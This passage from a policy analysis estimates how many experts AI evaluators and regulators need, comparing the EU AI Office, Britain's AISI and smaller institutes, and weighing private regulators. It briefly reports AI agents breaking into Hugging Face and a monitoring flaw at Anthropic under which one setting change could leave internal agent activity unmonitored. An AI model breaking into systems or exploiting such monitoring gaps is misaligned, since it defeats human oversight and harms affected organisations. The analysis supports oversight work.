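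FAR.AI, an American research nonprofit, leads the group that won the weapons contract. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), the group will work out how criminals might misuse models, build tests, attack models' safeguards and give the AI Office "assessments of frontier AI models". It will also brief the Commission regularly on new models and incidents. The EU has therefore outsourced more of the judgement about models than AISI usually does. This makes sense for an office with few evaluators, but it also makes the office more dependent on its suppliers.

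The contract also avoids the nationality rule, because FAR.AI can hire Americans to work on a European evaluation and the AI Office cannot. Another member of the group, the American nonprofit SecureBio (2026), had already won a contract for biological evaluations from the US center. This partly supports the comparative claim, because private bodies can draw on a wider pool of experts than the EU can under its own rule. But the EU wrote the rule and could make an exception for technical staff, as Britain does.

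The consortium's members have their own interests. SaferAI, which works on risk models for the consortium, also helped organise a public letter urging the Commission to use its powers with confidence. A company facing a fine could argue that a campaigner for tough enforcement helped write the test it failed. Technopolis Group, a consultancy, won the work on society-wide risks after helping the office prepare the code of practice that developers follow to show they comply with the Act (Technopolis Group).

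The office can also consult a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed on 1 June 2026 (European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026)). They advise on how to test models and can alert the office to a systemic risk. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 13 members from outside the EU, including Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning, and Miles Brundage, an American who used to work at OpenAI. Members serve renewable 24-month terms, and no country may have more than three.

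In October the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of their models. The panel's advice is useful to a small office, but most of the members have full-time university jobs and cannot run the office's evaluations. Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, is also a member, so he advises an office that pays his organisation. The Commission publishes members' declarations of interest, which lets outsiders spot such overlaps but does not remove them.

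### Smaller national institutes

Most other countries have set up much smaller institutes than Britain's, usually inside an existing organisation. The figures below mostly date from the institutes' first two years, and few governments publish staff numbers as regularly as AISI does.

| Country | Host | Staff or money | Published work on evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | A government agency for information technology | A few dozen staff | Guides to safety evaluation and red-teaming; joint tests |
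| Singapore | A research centre at Nanyang Technological University | S$50 million, granted to the centre in 2022, before it became the institute | Leading role in joint tests of languages and AI agents |
| South Korea | A state-funded electronics research institute | About 30 staff planned at launch | Joint tests |
| Canada | The federal industry ministry | C$50 million over five years | Joint tests; much of its money funds outside research |
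| France | Four existing public bodies working together | No separate legal body and no large staff of its own | Joint tests |

Canada's C$10 million a year is about US$7 million, less than even the US center receives. Montreal and Toronto have been hubs of machine-learning research for decades, so Canada has had experts to hire, but its government decided to pay mainly for research outside the institute.

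France's experts are hard to count because its AI safety institute draws on the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, a measurement laboratory and a government unit that examines digital platforms. These bodies employ many technical people, so a table that lists only new institutes makes France look less capable than it is.

### What countries can share

The institutes pool some of their work through an international network. Its ten founding members include the European Commission, Kenya and Australia, as well as the countries in the table. Members ran three joint testing exercises in the network's first year.

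In the first joint exercise, in November 2024, institutes ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, to find out how much small differences in set-up changed the scores. In the second, they tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Malay. Safeguards tended to work slightly less well in languages other than English, and human reviewers had to check the automatic marking. The third exercise, in July 2025, covered AI agents. Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of private information, and AISI led those on cyberattacks.

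The language tests are the best example of what small institutes can add. AISI has far more engineers than its Kenyan counterpart, but a Kenyan tester is more likely to notice that a chatbot's answer in Swahili is dangerous or makes no sense. A country can contribute this knowledge without hiring many machine-learning specialists.

Sharing also saves money, because countries do not each have to run the same test on the same model. Any government could read the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, for example, instead of paying for its own. Sharing is especially valuable inside the EU. Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament who helped draft the AI Act, has said that "most member states are almost broke" and are losing technical experts to companies that pay better.

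A small state still needs some staff of its own. AISI does not share all its findings, and somebody has to judge whether a British result applies to, say, a Korean hospital that uses the same model with different software. A country that relies on another's tests also relies on that country's access to models. When AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it had no results on that model to share. At AISI's rates, a team of ten mid-career researchers would cost about £1.3 million a year in salaries and pensions. Such a team could check and adapt other countries' work but not replace it.

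Countries could also hire together. Finland and Norway are leading a proposal, signed by 20 other countries and backed by the EU, for an international body to monitor AI safety. Such a body could offer researchers larger teams and more influence than a small national institute can. It would have to settle whom it could hire and how much it could pay. The AI Office's experience suggests that governments might insist on a balance of nationalities. The US government opposes international regulation of AI, so the body might have trouble getting access to American models.

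### What the strongest teams have in common

AISI has the largest known technical team of these bodies, the most money, and unusual freedom over pay and the nationality of its staff. The AI Office began with €46.5 million, less than half of AISI's initial £100 million, and must follow the Commission's ordinary staff rules. It has much greater legal powers than AISI, but its team is not larger.

A local research community seems to help less by itself, since neither the United States nor Canada has built an institute as large as AISI. Access to companies' newest models probably helps an institute recruit, but having a strong team may help it get that access just as much.

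Funding may also be a result of an institute's success, because ministers may give more money to an institute that has already impressed them. Britain also had a prime minister who took a personal interest in AISI from the start, and AISI works in English, the main language of AI research. With fewer than ten bodies to compare, and so many differences between them, nobody can tell which of these advantages helped most. Japan or the EU could provide better evidence by adopting AISI's rules on pay and nationality, keeping everything else the same, and seeing who applied.

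## From testing a few models to regulating an industry

Even the largest of these national teams does research rather than regulation. The AI Security Institute describes its work as research to "enable" the governance of advanced AI, and in November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that the institute "is not a regulator". The institute can tell ministers that a model is good at hacking, but a regulator would have to decide whether the model was too dangerous to sell, and defend that decision if the company sued.

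### What a regulator does besides testing

| Task | A testing institute | A regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Reports how well a model did | Decides in advance which results are unacceptable |
| Approval | Tells the developer about faults | Allows, restricts or blocks a release |
| Inspection | Tests the models it receives | Also checks how the company trains, guards and uses its models |
| Incidents | Studies those it learns about | Receives compulsory reports, investigates and orders changes |
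| Legal challenge | Defends its methods to other researchers | Justifies its decisions to a court |
| Coverage | Chooses which models to study | Applies the same rules to every company the law covers |

Researchers can estimate how much a model would help a novice make a weapon, but how much help a country should tolerate is a political question. The committee put the lack of agreed risk thresholds first among the ten gaps it identified, and said that a government accountable to Parliament must make such decisions. Neither hiring more engineers nor licensing private regulators would settle where the thresholds should be.

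The kind of rule also affects how many experts a regulator needs. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a proposal from the think tank GovAI, recommends a flexible, principles-based regulator for the most advanced AI development. The regulator's staff would have to decide what each principle required of each new model, which takes more judgement than checking a score against a fixed limit.

Governments need a rule that makes companies report incidents, as well as people to investigate them. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California's law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). The law covers only "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly around death, injury and catastrophic risk outside an evaluation. Three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's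 offices. They could not query the main model involved and had to keep to seven questions agreed beforehand, whereas a regulator with statutory powers could choose its own.

Investigators also have to keep records that will hold up in court. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, a federal court ordered the company to hand over a report by its own security consultant. An AI regulator's working notes could also become evidence, and a company's lawyers would look for any faulty prompt or undocumented change to a test.

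Not everyone who oversees AI in hospitals, banks and workplaces would need to understand frontier models. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied the auditors' size, how much of a model they could see and how many questions they could ask. Asking more questions and using a larger auditor helped more than seeing the model's inner workings when the task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. But seeing the inner workings was decisive for catching a developer that passed off the model's response to one question as its response to another.

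Both experiments used small artificial models, so they provide little evidence about how many staff regulators would need. But they suggest that a financial regulator could use good statisticians and plenty of data to check a lending model for discrimination, leaving the few specialists in model internals to work on deception.

### An estimate of the staff needed

For frontier models, a simple formula gives the number of people needed to run the tests:

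testers = models per year × person-weeks per model ÷ working weeks per person

AISI had tested more than 30 models by the time of DSIT's 2025–26 annual report, or about 12 a year. A working year of 1,650 hours is 44 weeks of 37.5 hours.

The time needed to assess each model is much less certain. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes two recent assessments inside AI companies. METR sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks to attack part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. Three people from METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days on the Hugging Face investigation, or 3.6 person-weeks. A narrow assessment therefore takes roughly four person-weeks, not counting preparation and follow-up.

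A regulator would want to know about more than one risk, so the table assumes that a full evaluation covers six subjects, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and the strength of safeguards. The middle column allows four person-weeks for each subject, and the last allows ten.

| Models a year | One narrow assessment (4 person-weeks) | Six subjects (24 person-weeks) | Six subjects in depth (60 person-weeks) |
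|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 tester | 7 testers | 16 testers |
| 30 | 3 | 16 | 41 |
| 60 | 5 | 33 | 82 |
| 120 | 11 | 65 | 164 |

Under these assumptions, AISI needs only 7 to 16 testers at its present pace, but it has more than 100 technical staff. The other 84 to 93 would be building tests, studying safeguards and doing other research. Much of that work does not grow with the number of models, because a team can run a finished test on any number of them. If AISI kept these people and added only testers, it could evaluate 120 models a year, ten times as many as now, with a technical staff of about 160 to 250, at most two and a half times its present size.

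The result depends heavily on how AISI's researchers divide their time. If half of them spend all their time testing, each model takes about 180 person-weeks, and 120 models would need about 550 people. AISI could make such estimates much more reliable by publishing how much staff time a typical evaluation takes.

Annual averages also understate the staff needed in the busiest weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI launched three models on 22 September 2026. A regulator would need 24 testers at the middle rate, or 60 at the higher one, to evaluate all three in three weeks. Even three weeks might be too short. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities, because they have no time to design new methods or rerun failed tests. Longer access would spread the work out,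 but it could delay releases.

The law would also have to define what counts as a new model. Ball observed in 2025 that developers were updating models almost weekly. If ten companies each made 50 updates a year and every update needed a full evaluation, the regulator would need about 270 testers even at the middle rate. Ball would regulate the company instead of each model, and he argues that governments can do this without a huge increase in capacity because so few companies work at the frontier.

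Charnock and colleagues want outside evaluators to work continuously inside each developer, checking how it monitors its internal agents, how it limits what those agents can do, and how well its models are aligned. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes a pilot that would occupy at least two auditors full-time for about three months. If each of Charnock and colleagues' three areas needed two full-time evaluators all year, ten companies would need 60.

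These figures suggest a rough size for a frontier regulator. Evaluating 60 models a year would take about 126 technical staff at the middle rate, and inspections would take another 60 staff. Five more could investigate 20 incidents a year at ten person-weeks each, bringing the total to about 190. If the regulator also needed one lawyer, policy specialist or manager for every two technical staff, it would employ nearly 300 people. Most of these inputs are assumptions, and the total excludes the staff needed to oversee the hospitals, banks and other businesses that use AI.

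If each cost as much as a mid-career AISI researcher, 190 technical staff would cost about £24 million a year in pay and pensions. AISI has grown by roughly 40 technical staff a year, and at that pace it could add the extra 90 in a little over two years. This expansion is large but realistic, though the shortage of research directors to lead the new teams could slow it down.

### Whether AI agents could do the work

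AI agents already do part of this work, at least for private evaluators. The Hugging Face incident produced so much material that METR and Redwood had to leave much of the analysis to agents, which were often unreliable, according to Charnock and colleagues. AISI uses software to search its test transcripts for suspicious behaviour, but it is unclear how much staff time agents save at either AISI or the US center.

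If agents halved the time testers spent on each model, the technical staff needed to evaluate 60 models would fall only from 126 to about 110. To make a big difference, agents would have to build good tests as well as run them. A regulator would also need people to check the agents' work, particularly when an agent came from a company under investigation.

### Private regulators would fish in the same pool

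Private regulators would want to hire the same cyber specialists and machine-learning researchers as AISI, and AI companies would outbid many of these regulators too. Charnock and colleagues warn that the few organisations able to assess a frontier developer from the inside may have to take staff off pre-deployment evaluations to do so. Checking whether alignment methods will work on future models may take expertise comparable to a senior alignment researcher's, the kind AISI finds hardest to recruit.

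Cavanaugh and Camilleri put Britain's AI assurance industry at 12,500 jobs, but only some of those workers could test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, because "assurance" covers everything from model evaluation to verification technology. Even Resolution, the well-funded nonprofit that former AISI researchers founded, plans to have fewer staff than AISI's technical team.

A small private team can still do excellent work. In three weeks, one METR evaluator found several previously unknown weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring. In one case, changing a single setting could make the system mislabel an internal agent's activity, which would then probably go unmonitored. METR thought this flaw would have been very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. One skilled person with good access may be more useful than a large team that sees only the finished model.

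Demand for these people is about to grow. From 2028, an Illinois law, SB 315, will require large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with the law. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models also calls for qualified independent evaluators. Under a bill in Ohio, courts could presume that developers who submit to a licensed verifier took reasonable care, unless someone proved otherwise.

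The Illinois audits alone may not need many people. The proposed pilot of comprehension audits would take about 1,000 auditor hours, so six audits of that size would need fewer than four full-time staff. Accountants or lawyers could do some of the work, since the auditors would be checking compliance with a law.

Continuous assessments would need far more experts. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham named independent verification as one of four principles for controlling AI and suggested that the experts might work inside the labs (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Placing six evaluators in each of six companies would take 36 people, most of whom would have to come from AISI, nonprofits or the AI companies themselves. Charnock and colleagues expect growing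 demand to increase the supply of evaluators over time, but the first few years could be difficult.

### The advantages of private regulators

Higher pay and permanent jobs might attract people who would never join the civil service. A private regulator would also find it easier to move quickly when a new risk appeared, because it would not have to follow civil service recruitment rules.

Private bodies can also try different methods at the same time. In March 2026 METR, a private evaluator, carried out the first assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems, an important kind of inspection. This is good evidence for Hadfield and Clark's view that private organisations will develop better ways to regulate. Public teams invent things too, as AISI did with Inspect, but one agency is likely to commit itself to one approach, and its mistakes would then affect every company it oversaw.

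Hadfield and Clark also expect private regulators to work across borders, with a licence from each country where they operate. Ten governments could then rely on the same test instead of each hiring people to run it. Public institutes can also share results, but they depend on relations between their governments, as AISI found when the White House restricted its access.

Competition requires more staff, however. If three regulators each needed 50 people to build tests, they would need 150 between them before anyone evaluated a model, while a single public body would need only 50. Private regulators could reduce the duplication by sharing free software or by specialising, with one testing for biological risks and another for cyberattacks. But the more they shared or specialised, the less they would benefit from having several teams work on the same problem.

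### What they would still need from the state

Private regulators would still depend on the government for security clearances, classified information and any power to compel a company to cooperate. The government might prefer to keep the most sensitive tests for its own evaluators.

Pressure from clients would be harder to remove, because AI companies would choose and pay their regulators. Companies already have a good deal of control over what the public learns from assessments. Goyal and colleagues note that OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report on the Hugging Face incident. Byrne, an MP who chairs the business committee, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

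Some redactions are reasonable, since a report that explained how to evade a company's monitoring would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues would give developers only a narrow right to redact, leave editorial control with the evaluator and require the evaluator to tell readers when a redaction affects the conclusions. But they also mention contracts that would let a developer withdraw before the evaluator published anything, which might mean readers never see the worst reports.

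Licence conditions could ban these contracts. They could also copy the American law that bars some senior bank examiners for one year from taking paid work with a bank they examined.

A company can replace a private regulator it dislikes. Public regulators face political pressure instead, as the troubles of the US center show, and a president can dismiss their officials. Licensing several regulators would make it harder for a government to silence them all, provided it could not withdraw their licences without good reason.

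### The best case for licensing

Supporters of regulatory markets can accept that AISI is a success and use it to argue for licensing. Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes private verification of AI, accept that markets cannot govern AI alone. In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, they say that only governments can set standards that bind everyone, decide who is liable for harm, and grant or withdraw licences.

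A small public team could make this work if its experts could tell which private regulators were doing their job well. If private regulators evaluated 120 models a year, AISI could retest 12 of them at its present pace and compare the results. It could choose the models without warning, so private regulators would have to assume that AISI might check any evaluation. A regulator that repeatedly missed faults that AISI found could lose its licence.

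American finance has a similar arrangement. FINRA, a private nonprofit, regulates thousands of brokerage firms under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). But the SEC has many experts of its own, and brokerage rules change more slowly than AI models do. A supervisor of AI regulators would have to keep learning how to test new models, or it would gradually lose the ability to judge tests done by others.

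Licensing would probably use more experts in total than direct regulation, because the government would keep its own team while private regulators built theirs. That is worth doing if private salaries attract people from AI companies who would otherwise do no oversight. If private regulators mostly hired from AISI, they would weaken the body meant to supervise them.

The government would also have to be able to act on a bad audit. If only two licensed regulators could test for biological risks and one of them failed an audit, taking away its licence could leave half the industry without a regulator. The other might not have enough staff to take on the failed regulator's clients. Officials would then have to let the failed regulator carry on, halt its clients' releases or send in public testers. To be able to send in testers, the government would need more people than it takes to audit one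 evaluation in ten.
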